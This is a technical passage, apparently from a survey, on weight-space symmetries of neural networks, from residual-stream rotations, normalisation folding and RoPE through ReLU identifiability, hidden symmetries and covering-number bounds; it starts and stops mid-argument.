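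Doubling the first coordinate shows why other maps fail. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. If we double the first coordinate, normalise, and then halve it again, the first vector comes out at 0.69 times its proper length and the second at 0.59 times. The error depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can correct it for every input.

### Carrying out a rotation

Real normalisation layers have learned parameters, which we have to move into the neighbouring matrices before rotating. RMSNorm usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a gain. If diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix of gains and W is a reading matrix, then

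(RMSNorm(x) diag(γ)) W = RMSNorm(x) (diag(γ)W),

so we can replace W with diag(γ)W and set the gains to 1. This step is called folding.

LayerNorm, the older design, also subtracts the vector's mean before dividing, then adds a learned shift β. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the centring matrix C = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is a column of d ones. Each vector in the stream is a sum of an embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, so we can centre these terms by multiplying E and every writing matrix by C. The stream then always has mean zero, and LayerNorm's division is the same as RMSNorm's. The function stays the same because every component reads the stream through a LayerNorm, which would have removed the mean anyway. Multiplying the shift by the next layer's weight matrix W gives a constant βW, which we add to that layer's bias.

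Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues introduced this procedure in *SliceGPT* (2024) and proved that any rotation of the converted network preserves its output. The table gives the full change, including the overall scale g that Li and Shen add. The matrix C and the shift β appear only in LayerNorm models.

| Weights | After folding and centring | After rotating by G and scaling by g |
|---|---|---|
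| Embedding E | EC | gECG |
| Reading matrix W | diag(γ)W | Gᵀdiag(γ)W |
| Bias b after a reading matrix | b + βW | b + βW |
| Writing matrix W | WC | gWCG |
| Bias b after a writing matrix | bC | gbCG |
| Unembedding U | diag(γ)U | Gᵀdiag(γ)U |

To check the last column, follow the stream upwards. Suppose a vector x has become gxG. RMSNorm removes g and produces RMSNorm(x)G, and the Gᵀ in the reading matrix cancels G, so queries, keys, values and neurons are exactly what they were. If the layer used to add z to the stream, it now adds gzG, and the sum is g(x + z)G. The same argument applies at every layer until the unembedding cancels the last G. (As with batch normalisation, a tiny added constant makes the scale slightly inexact, but it doesn't affect the rotation.)

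LayerNorm models need the conversion. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that centring singles out one direction, the vector of all ones. Without the conversion, a rotation has to map that vector to a multiple of itself.

### What happens if the gains stay in place

Folding is necessary because a list of gains can represent only a diagonal matrix. Suppose we rotate the stream by G, multiply the reading matrix by Gᵀ and keep the norm, with new gains γ′. The output is unchanged only if

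diag(γ′) = Gᵀ diag(γ) G.

With two coordinates, gains of 1 and 3, and a 45-degree rotation, the right side has 2s on its diagonal and 1s off it, so no choice of gains satisfies the equation. If all the gains differ, G can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves this for RMSNorm and finds that LayerNorm allows only reordering and a single sign flip of all coordinates at once. Two coordinates can rotate into each other only if their gains agree at every norm on the stream. Sweeney checked five public language models and found no such pair, although single layers had up to 345 coordinates with tied gains. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) also keeps the norms' parameters separate, and its symmetry group contains only permutations of the stream.

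These results assume that the reading matrices change by Gᵀ alone. If no gain is zero, we can leave the gains untouched and replace W with diag(γ)⁻¹Gᵀdiag(γ)W, which folds the gains in, rotates, and then removes them. With this replacement, every rotation leaves the function unchanged even when the gains remain in the model.

The smaller group is still the right one for data stored coordinate by coordinate. Sweeney reordered the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B's residual stream and flipped signs, then transferred to the modified model a small set of weight updates trained on the original to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy was 0.944, compared with 0.945 before the transfer. When the transfer ignored the signs, accuracy fell to 0.523, no better than without the updates.

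Some gains cannot be folded into the next matrix. Gemma 2, for example, also normalises each layer's output just before adding it to the stream, so no matrix follows those gains. If they all differ in size, the stream allows only reordering and sign flips.

### Rotary position embeddings

Attention as described so far ignores the order of the tokens. Most recent language models supply it through rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which group the k coordinates of each query and key into k/2 pairs. At position m, RoPE rotates the j-th pair by the angle mθⱼ, with a different frequency θⱼ for each pair. The score then depends on the distance t between two positions:

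xₘ W_Q Rₜ W_Kᵀ xₙᵀ / √k,

where Rₜ rotates the j-th pair by tθⱼ. Changing W_Q to W_QM and W_K to W_KM⁻ᵀ now puts MRₜM⁻¹ in the middle, so the score stays the same only if M commutes with the rotations, MRₜ = RₜM for every t.

A map M that commutes with R₁ also commutes with the inverse R₋₁, and so with the sum R₁ + R₋₁. This sum multiplies the j-th pair by 2cos θⱼ, because the sine terms of the two opposite rotations cancel. The 2 × 2 block of M that carries pair j into a different pair l must therefore give the same result when multiplied by 2cos θⱼ as when multiplied by 2cos θₗ. The frequencies are distinct and lie between 0 and 1 radian, so these factors differ and the block is zero. This means M acts on each pair separately. Within a pair, comparing entries shows that a block commutes with the rotation only if its rows are (a, −b) and (b, a), which is a rotation combined with a change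 of scale.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same freedom as one nonzero complex number per pair. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs, which give 128 free real numbers, compared with 16,384 in an unrestricted M. Reflections are not allowed, as *FPTQuant* (2025) notes, because swapping the two coordinates of a pair reverses the direction in which RoPE rotates them. If some pairs have the same frequency, M can also mix them, according to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026).

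RoPE doesn't act on values, so N can still be any invertible matrix. With RoPE, however, the key bias affects the attention weights, because its contribution to a score varies with the distance between query and key and softmax no longer cancels it.

Older models instead add a vector of sines and cosines to the embedding at each position. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves M unrestricted, since it changes only the head's input. It does restrict rotations of the stream, because they must rotate the position vectors too, and a fixed formula generates those vectors, so changing the weights can't rotate them. Learned position vectors are weights and can rotate with the rest.

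### Normalised queries, shared keys and tied embeddings

Some models apply RMSNorm, with gains, to each query and key before RoPE. *WUSH-KV* (2026) shows that, for generic gains, the only coordinate changes that pass through both steps are sign flips of whole RoPE pairs. Normalisation rules out scaling pairs separately, and unequal gains within a pair rule out every rotation except a half turn. W_Q and the gains still have some continuous freedom. The overall size of W_Q no longer affects the output, and multiplying a pair's query gains by a factor has no effect if its key gains are divided by the same factor.

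Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. Every query head in a group must compensate for the same change to the shared keys, so there is one choice of map per group instead of one per head. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) explains this for rescaling, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) does so for rotations of the values. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads therefore has 8 choices each of M and N. Reordering the query heads within a group, or reordering whole groups, also leaves the function unchanged.

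Models with tied embeddings use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so U = Eᵀ. Rotations preserve this tie, because replacing E with EG also replaces U with GᵀEᵀ, as the table requires. But folding the final norm's gains into U would also change E, so using all rotations requires storing U separately. If the matrices stay tied and the final gains all differ, only reordering and sign flips remain.

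### Rotations in compression and quantisation

Engineers use these symmetries to reduce the computation needed to run large models. SliceGPT rotates the residual stream so that its new axes are the principal components of the activations, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. This rotation leaves the network's function unchanged. The only approximation comes from then deleting the axes with the least variation, along with the matching rows of the reading matrices and columns of the writing matrices.

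Ashkboos and colleagues found that the principal components differed from layer to layer, so they gave each layer its own rotation. The skip connection normally rules out separate rotations, and they had to add a matrix to it that converts each layer's axes to the next layer's. At a slicing level of 25 percent, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on WikiText-2 rose from 3.32 to 4.60 for Llama-2 70B. It rose much less for OPT 66B, from 9.33 to 9.68. The sliced Llama model kept 96 percent of the original's accuracy on a set of standard tasks, and 99 percent after brief further training.

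Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. It works badly when a few entries of a vector are far larger than the rest, because the few values it can store have to cover the whole range and the small entries all round to nearly the same value. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) spreads such outliers across all coordinates with a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, this matrix turns a single entry of 20 into 4,096 entries of magnitude about 0.3.

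The symmetry's limits determine which of QuaRot's rotations add no computation at run time. QuaRot multiplies the residual stream's rotation into the weights in advance, along with a rotation of each head's values, which is a special case of N. RoPE prevents queries and keys from being handled this way, so QuaRot rotates them at run time, after RoPE is applied. The activation function prevents it for the feed-forward neurons, so QuaRot rotates these at run time too. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, Llama-2 70B lost at most 0.47 in perplexity and kept 99 percent of its accuracy on standard tasks.

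*ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for the rotations that make the weight matrices easiest to compress, and treats SliceGPT as a special case. *FPTQuant* multiplies the scaled rotations that commute with RoPE into the query and key matrices, but *GaugeQuant* leaves these rotations out on the grounds that they have too few adjustable parameters to suppress outliers. *DFRot* (2024) found that rotation hardly reduces the 4-bit quantization error on the rare tokens with extremely large activations.

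### Preferred axes in trained models

The outliers that QuaRot removes indicate that something in a transformer distinguishes some axes of the stream from others. Otherwise, large features should be spread over many coordinates. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large language models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 stream coordinates produced outliers.

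The researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of a set of numbers' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. The coordinates of a vector should look normally distributed if its features point in random directions. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to them.

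LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, because it treats the coordinates separately. The researchers replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, but the outliers remained and if anything became more extreme. Rounding error was another possible cause. With the new norm, any rotation of the residual stream should leave the model's function unchanged, so the researchers multiplied a random rotation into the weights. The loss changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds, so rounding in the forward pass does not depend noticeably on the choice of axes.

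They then trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models learned as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. When all layers used the same rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. When every read and write had its own rotation, the tails nearly disappeared. The outliers follow the axes in which the model stores its weights and depend on many layers sharing those axes.

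Elhage and colleagues therefore considered Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the likely cause, but they did not test this by changing the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have gradients 3 and 4. Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4) in both cases.

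The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later reported that a 12-million-parameter model trained on short stories developed outlier coordinates with Adam and no preferred basis with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). This is the most direct evidence that Adam causes the preferred basis. However, the model is tiny, and SGD usually trains transformers less well, so the two versions may have differed in other ways.

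Gradient descent updates two equivalent weight settings in equivalent ways only if they differ by a rotation. If we multiply W_Q by c and divide W_K by c, the gradient for W_Q is divided by c, but the step would have to be multiplied by c to keep the two versions equivalent. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* concludes that no standard optimiser treats all equivalent weight settings of a transformer alike. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore start to compute different functions as soon as training continues.

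Sweeney compared the residual streams of public models. Between models fine-tuned from the same base, 96 to 100 percent of the stream's coordinates kept their places, as expected if fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. Between separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no reordering with sign flips matched the streams as a whole, and only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of the coordinates had stable counterparts. Training may give each model preferred axes, but separately trained models do not appear to share the same axes in a different order.

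## Whether other weight settings compute the same function

Two weight settings can compute the same function even when no known symmetry relates them. Whether this happens depends on the activation function and the weights.

### Tanh networks

In tanh networks, permutations and sign flips account for all equivalent settings as long as the weights avoid certain special values. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) traces this result to two earlier papers. Sussmann (1992) gave conditions under which the smallest network that computes a function is unique up to symmetry. Fefferman (1994) gave conditions under which a tanh network's function determines its architecture and weights.

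A network with one input and one hidden layer shows why this is possible. Suppose it computes

f(x) = c + a₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙx + bₙ),

where no aⱼ or wⱼ is zero and no two neurons have the same pair (w, b), even after a sign flip. The values of f on the real line also determine its values for complex x, where tanh(z) goes to infinity at z = ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on. Neuron j therefore makes f infinite at a column of points above and below x = −bⱼ/wⱼ. The nearest of these points lies π/(2|wⱼ|) from the real line, so its position gives both bⱼ/wⱼ and |wⱼ|. Near such a point x₀, f behaves like (aⱼ/wⱼ)/(x − x₀), which gives aⱼ/wⱼ. Only the sign of wⱼ remains unknown, and reversing it reverses bⱼ and aⱼ too, which is the sign flip.

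If several neurons share a column, the point nearest the real line comes from the neuron with the largest |wⱼ|. We can subtract that neuron's term from f and repeat until only the constant c remains. Therefore, for a two-neuron network that meets these conditions, the eight versions from reordering and sign flips make up the entire fibre.

### Redundant neurons

These conditions exclude redundant neurons, which allow many more weight settings to compute the same function. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes these settings for networks with one hidden layer. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so 2 tanh(x) equals (2 − t) tanh(x) + t tanh(x) for every t. If a group of neurons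 has the same incoming weights and its outgoing weights add up to zero, the neurons' contributions cancel, and the shared incoming weights can again take any values. These changes preserve the function only at particular weight settings, so none of them is a symmetry.

A single spare neuron is enough to connect the permuted copies of a network. Suppose a function needs two neurons, A and B, and the network has three places for neurons. A is in place 1, B is in place 2, and the neuron in place 3 has zero outgoing weights. We can swap A and B without changing the function at any point along the way:

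1. Move the incoming weights in place 3 to those of A, then gradually transfer A's outgoing weights from place 1 to place 3.
2. Place 1 now has zero outgoing weights, so move its incoming weights to those of B and transfer B's outgoing weights from place 2 to place 1.
3. Move the incoming weights in place 2 to those of A and transfer A's outgoing weights from place 3 to place 2.

If the network has only two neurons, the two orderings of A and B are isolated points in weight space. If it has three, the equivalent settings form a connected set of 12 flat pieces. For a function that needs three neurons, the equivalent settings in a network with four form 60 such pieces.

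Şimşek and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with several hidden layers. If the smallest network that reaches zero loss is unique up to permutation of its neurons, adding one neuron to every hidden layer joins all its permuted copies into one connected set of zero-loss weight settings. The proof assumes a continuously differentiable activation function, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks, where rescaling the weights gives further equivalent settings.

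They also prove that, for one hidden layer and certain smooth activation functions, only duplicated and cancelling neurons create extra equivalent weight settings. This theorem assumes unlimited data covering all possible inputs. It doesn't apply to softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ). Since softplus(z) − softplus(−z) = z, softplus neurons with different incoming weights can combine into a linear function.

To check the theorem, Şimşek and colleagues generated data with a network of four hidden neurons, then trained 50 networks with ten hidden neurons each on that data. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden neurons in the trained networks was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group that contributed nothing. For example, 34 had zero outgoing weights and 54 belonged to cancelling pairs.

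### Reading a ReLU network's weights from its creases

A ReLU network's function consists of linear pieces that meet at creases, where a neuron switches on or off. The earlier example f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 3 ReLU(2 − x) has slopes −3, −1 and 2, with creases at x = 1 and x = 2. The position of a crease gives the ratio of a neuron's bias to its incoming weight. The change in slope gives the size of the incoming weight times the outgoing weight. Rescaling can change both weights without changing this product, so their individual sizes cannot be recovered from the function.

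A crease also doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. Because ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, reversing a neuron's direction changes the function by a linear term, which usually gives the direction away. However, the linear terms from several neurons can cancel:

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(2 − x) = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 2) + 1.

Both sides equal 2 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1.5 and 2 at x = 3. No permutation or rescaling turns one side into the other, because rescaling uses only positive factors. So even a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons can have a hidden symmetry.

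With two inputs, the crease of each first-layer neuron is a straight line, and the creases of later neurons bend. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let a second-layer neuron compute ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 1). Its crease runs along x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative, along x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 where both inputs are positive, and along x₂ = ½ where x₁ is negative. It bends at the two axes, which are the creases of the first layer. When the crease crosses the vertical axis into negative x₁, h₁ becomes zero and x₁ drops out of the equation. The angle of the bend therefore shows the size of the weight on h₁ relative to the weight on h₂.

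*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) uses this to recover a network's weights from its outputs alone. The algorithm samples long line segments through the input space and searches each one for points where the slope changes. Each such point lies on a boundary produced by one neuron. The algorithm fits a hyperplane to the boundary near the point, then checks distant points on that hyperplane to see whether the boundary continues straight. If it does, the neuron belongs to the first layer. To recover later layers, the algorithm follows boundaries to where they meet those of earlier neurons and measures how they bend. In experiments it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

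The two main conditions of the theory behind the method are that every crease is visible in the function, with a different linear formula on each side, and that the creases of any two connected neurons meet somewhere. Rolnick and Körding prove that the creases then determine the architecture and all hidden-layer weights up to permutation and rescaling, except for a set of networks with zero volume in weight space. The first condition fails if a later layer outputs zero throughout some region, which removes any creases that earlier layers make there. If the creases of two connected neurons never meet, the method has no bend from which to measure the weight between those neurons.

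Grillo and Montúfar identify two limits of this result. The directions of the neurons in the last hidden layer can remain ambiguous, as in the identity above. The theorem also compares only networks that meet its conditions, so it leaves open whether a network that does not meet them computes the same function.

They also give an example in which the function doesn't show which layer a crease comes from. With h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), take

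f(x) = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) − ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1).

We get the same function from h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) with

f(x) = ReLU(½h₁ − (3/2)h₂ − ½) − ReLU(½h₁ − ½h₂ − ½).

Both networks output −1 at the point (3, 1), for instance. The function has three creases that meet at (1, 0). For each crease, there is a network in which it comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second. This requires special weights that make the creases line up exactly and partly cancel.

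### How hidden symmetries arise

Hidden symmetries can also occur without such exact coincidences. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) point out that the weight settings with hidden symmetries fill a positive volume of weight space in every ReLU architecture with a hidden layer. Their main theorem shows that the settings without hidden symmetries also fill a positive volume if no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Random initialisation can therefore produce both types of network in these architectures.

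They describe four mechanisms. In the first, a neuron is inactive for every input. This happens, for example, when a second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, because the activations it receives are never negative. Small changes to its incoming weights, and any changes to its outgoing weights, have no effect.

The second involves two connected neurons that are never active at the same time. Take one input x, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron that computes

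g = ReLU(w h₁ + h₂ − 1).

If w is zero or negative, g is active only when x < −1, where h₁ = 0. So g equals ReLU(−x − 1) for every such w, and w = −1 and w = −50 give the same function. If w is positive, g is also active for x > 1/w, so any change to w changes the function.

A third mechanism is the loss of detail in later layers. A later neuron may output zero throughout a region where earlier neurons create creases, and weights that matter only in that region then have no effect on the output. The fourth mechanism arises when all the activation vectors that reach a neuron lie in a lower-dimensional flat set. For example, if h₁ + h₂ = 1 for every input, we can add any number t to the neuron's weights on h₁ and h₂ and subtract t from its bias, because the neuron's input changes by t(h₁ + h₂ − 1) = 0.

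It may seem that a network without removable neurons should have no such freedom. Grillo and Montúfar show that this is false by constructing networks whose last hidden layer contains two neurons, p and q, that are active for every input. ReLU has no effect on them, so they behave like two neurons of a linear network. We can replace q with q + 0.1p and subtract 0.1 times q's outgoing weights from p's, because

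vₚp + v_q q = (vₚ − 0.1v_q)p + v_q(q + 0.1p).

More generally, any invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity can mix the two neurons. Such matrices have four free entries. Rescaling p and q separately accounts for two of these, which leaves a two-dimensional hidden symmetry.

Grillo and Montúfar compare dimensions to show that most of these networks need all their neurons. The functions these networks compute form a set with two fewer dimensions than the set of all functions the architecture can compute. Removing even one neuron lowers the dimension of the larger set by at least three, so smaller networks can't compute all of these functions. The construction gives a positive volume of weight settings. It requires at least two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers, with at least four neurons in the last hidden layer and at least two in each of the others.

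### Functional dimension

Functional dimension measures how many independent small changes to the weights affect the function. To calculate it, we choose a set of inputs and find the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. These derivatives form a matrix with one column per weight, and the functional dimension is the highest rank this matrix can have over all choices of inputs. Rescaling gives each hidden neuron one direction that leaves the function unchanged, so the functional dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output has 15 weights and biases and 4 hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is at most 11.

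Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two reaches this limit at some weight settings. They also prove that each of these architectures has an open set of weight settings that are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling. Earlier results covered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output (Phuong and Lampert) and networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input (Grigsby and colleagues). The "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures, and they do not show that most weight settings within an architecture are identifiable.

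Their proof also closes gaps in the earlier arguments. Grigsby and colleagues had built networks in which the creases of neighbouring layers meet, but a later layer can be inactive around a meeting point, and then the function doesn't show that the creases meet there. Grillo and Montúfar choose each layer so that every relevant input activates at least one of its neurons. They then show that any other typical setting with the same function must also satisfy Rolnick and Körding's conditions. They rule out atypical settings because these form a lower-dimensional set and cannot account for all the functions in question. The question remains open for architectures with a layer of width one. Grillo and Montúfar tentatively conjecture that some of these have no identifiable settings at all.

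Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often randomly initialised networks reach the upper limit. They drew 5,000 networks for each architecture and computed the rank on a large random sample of inputs. The table gives the share of networks with full functional dimension when the input and all hidden layers have the same width. Depth counts the layers of weights, so a network of depth 4 has three hidden layers.

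| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Depth reduces the share sharply. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that deeper networks have more inactive neurons and more creases that later layers erase. Increasing width and input dimension together raises the share, perhaps because creases are more likely to meet in higher-dimensional spaces. When the researchers kept the input dimension at 5 and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly.

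These numbers can overstate or understate hidden symmetry. A finite sample of inputs can miss a small region where some weight matters, so the measured rank may be too low. Full functional dimension rules out only continuous hidden symmetries. It can't rule out identities like the one with the two reversed neurons, which relates isolated settings, because the rank at one setting gives no information about distant settings. The experiment also covers only untrained networks far smaller than those in practical use.

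In the wider, shallower networks, the functional dimensions cluster at values separated by roughly the width of the network, and nobody has explained why. An inactive neuron should lower the dimension by twice the width, since it has about that many incoming and outgoing weights, and a pair of neurons that are never active together should lower it by one. Grigsby and colleagues think one of the other two mechanisms may be responsible.

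### Maps that work at every weight setting

Hidden symmetries exist only at some weight settings, so permutation and positive rescaling may still be the only symmetries that work at all of them. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove this for a large class of maps from the whole weight space to itself, the quasianalytic ones. Any such map that never changes the function combines a single fixed permutation with rescaling by positive factors, which may vary with the weights. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations and at least two neurons or channels in every hidden layer. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a fixed factor below 1 instead of setting them to zero.

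A quasianalytic map is smooth, and its Taylor series at any one point determines it everywhere. If two such maps agree on a small open region, they agree on the whole space. This property separates symmetries of the whole space from hidden symmetries. In the example with g = ReLU(w h₁ + h₂ − 1), a map that changes w only when w is negative agrees with the identity map wherever w ≥ 0. If it were quasianalytic, it would therefore be the identity everywhere.

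The theorem would be false for maps that are merely smooth. Take a neuron in the second hidden layer of a ReLU network. If its incoming weights u₁, …, uₙ and its bias b are all negative, add

exp(1/u₁ + … + 1/uₙ + 1/b)

to one of its outgoing weights. Otherwise, change nothing. The added amount and all its derivatives shrink to zero as any of these numbers approaches zero from below, so the map is smooth. We can undo it by subtracting the same amount. It never changes the function, because it acts only when the neuron is inactive for every input, yet it is neither a permutation nor a rescaling. Deng and colleagues' result therefore depends on excluding maps that act in one region and do nothing in another. This restriction is natural for a symmetry given by a single formula, but it means that the theorem doesn't determine the fibre of any particular function.

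### Counting distinguishable functions

Deng and colleagues use the two symmetries to count how many functions a network can compute at a given resolution. They consider the class of functions the network can compute when the inputs are restricted to a bounded region and every weight lies between −B and B. The covering number at resolution ε is the smallest number of functions in this class such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them at every input.

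Let S be the number of weights and biases. A grid over all of them, with spacing proportional to ε, shows that the covering number is at most of order (1/ε)^S. Let H be the number of neurons or channels whose scales we can choose independently, and let G be the number of ways to permute them. In a fully connected network, H is the number of hidden neurons and G is the product of the factorials of the layer widths. Rescaling removes one dimension per neuron, and each function appears in up to G orders, so the upper bound falls to order

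(1/ε)^(S−H) / G.

For a network with one input, 128 hidden neurons and one output, S is 385 and H is 128. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, rescaling lowers the count from 10⁷⁷⁰ to 10⁵¹⁴. Permutation divides the count by 128!, which is about 4 × 10²¹⁵. The relative saving is much smaller in wide, deep networks. With W neurons in every layer, rescaling removes about one dimension in W + 1.

Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, S − H, for all the architectures they consider, so the exponent can't be lowered further. Continuous hidden symmetries don't contradict this, because the settings that have them produce lower-dimensional sets of functions, which need far fewer covering functions when ε is small. The exponent also limits accuracy in regression. With n examples and Gaussian noise of variance s², no method can have a worst-case expected squared error below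 about s²(S − H)/n when n is large.

The division by G is exact for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Deng and colleagues also assume what they call generic identifiability, which means that almost every setting with full functional dimension shares its function only with its own permuted and rescaled versions. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem gives an open set of identifiable settings, but this set may be small, and whether deeper architectures satisfy the assumption remains an open problem. The networks with two always-active neurons are not counterexamples, because they lack full functional dimension.

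### Preserving the outputs on a finite data set

Many more weight changes are possible if only the outputs on a particular set of inputs have to stay the same. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) consider k inputs and a hidden layer with more than k neurons. They pick k neurons whose activations on these inputs form an invertible k × k matrix. They can then change the incoming and outgoing weights of any other neuron freely. To restore the outputs on all k inputs, they adjust the chosen neurons' outgoing weights by solving k linear equations for each output neuron.

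For example, take the inputs x = 1 and x = 2. The neuron ReLU(x) has activations (1, 2) on these inputs, and ReLU(x − 1) has activations (0, 1). A third neuron, ReLU(3 − x), has activations (2, 1). Raising its outgoing weight by 1 adds (2, 1) to the network's outputs. To cancel this, we lower the first neuron's outgoing weight by 2 and raise the second's by 3, since

−2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (0, 1) = (−2, −1).

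The outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 are unchanged, but the output at x = 0 has risen by 3.

With n hidden neurons, k data points, d inputs to the layer and m outputs, this construction has (n − k)(d + m) free parameters. For example, a layer with 1,000 neurons, 50 inputs, 10 outputs and no biases has 60,000 weights. If only the outputs on 100 data points matter, 54,000 parameters can vary freely. The construction no longer works once there are at least as many data points as neurons.

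Zhao and colleagues also prove a kind of completeness for smooth activation functions. They fix the data and the k chosen neurons, and consider smooth deformations of weight space that start from the identity and preserve the outputs throughout. The deformations must leave everything outside a bounded region unchanged and avoid settings where the k × k matrix is not invertible. The end result of any such deformation can be reached in a finite sequence of steps, each of which changes at most k + 1 neurons and preserves their combined output. One can therefore search for these symmetries in small parts of a large layer.

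Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, give conditions under which a deep ReLU network's outputs on finitely many inputs determine its weights locally, up to permutation and rescaling. They describe the network by quantities that rescaling doesn't change and on which the outputs depend linearly within a small neighbourhood. For networks with one hidden layer, they also give necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the weights from the function's values on a bounded set of inputs.

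### Attention

A single attention head in the basic design, without biases or position embeddings, is simple enough to settle directly. If the input has one token x, all the attention goes to it, and the head outputs xW_VW_O. The head's function therefore determines the OV product. Now give it two tokens x and y, and let a be the weight that y's position places on x. The output at that position is

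a xW_VW_O + (1 − a) yW_VW_O,

which determines a as long as the two tokens have different values after the OV product. The softmax formula then gives

ln(a / (1 − a)) = y W_QW_Kᵀ (x − y)ᵀ / √k.

The head's outputs across all x and y determine the whole QK product, provided the OV product is not zero. If all four matrices also have rank k, the only other settings of the head that compute the same function are those given by the invertible maps M and N from the previous section. If the OV product is zero, the head always outputs zero, so its query and key matrices can take any values.

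Attention heads in one layer can be redundant in the same way as duplicated neurons. If two heads have the same query, key and value matrices, only the sum of their output matrices affects the layer's output. We can therefore subtract any matrix from one output matrix and add it to the other without changing the function.

Recent work has started to classify the symmetries of transformers, and Grillo and Montúfar cite a 2025 paper by Tran and colleagues as part of it. A result for one attention layer would not settle the question for a whole transformer, because other layers, normalisation and the residual stream could create equivalences that no single layer has. Deng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover attention, normalisation layers or GELU. Zhao and colleagues say that for most architectures it is still an open question whether further symmetries exist and how many there are.

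## How much a fixed function leaves open about the hidden layers

Counting the known symmetries gives a lower limit on how much freedom a fixed function leaves in the weights, because nobody knows every way two weight settings can compute the same function. For discrete symmetries, we count the equivalent copies of a weight setting, and for continuous ones, the dimensions along which the weights can vary without changing the function.

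### Counting the symmetries of real architectures

A ReLU network for classifying handwritten digits might have 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 10 outputs. Its weights and biases number

(784 × 512 + 512) + (512 × 512 + 512) + (512 × 10 + 10) = 669,706.

The neurons in one hidden layer can be ordered in 512! ways, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹⁶⁶. With two such layers, the network has (512!)², or about 10²³³³, permuted copies. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives counts of 10³⁵¹⁶⁰ for VGG16 and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, two common image classifiers. Rescaling adds only one continuous direction per hidden neuron, for a total of 1,024, or 0.15 percent of the 669,706 dimensions of the network's parameter space.

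GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 124 million weights. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads of width 64 and 3,072 feed-forward neurons, and its residual stream has 768 coordinates. Reordering the heads and neurons gives

(12! × 3072!)¹² ≈ 10¹¹²⁶⁸⁰

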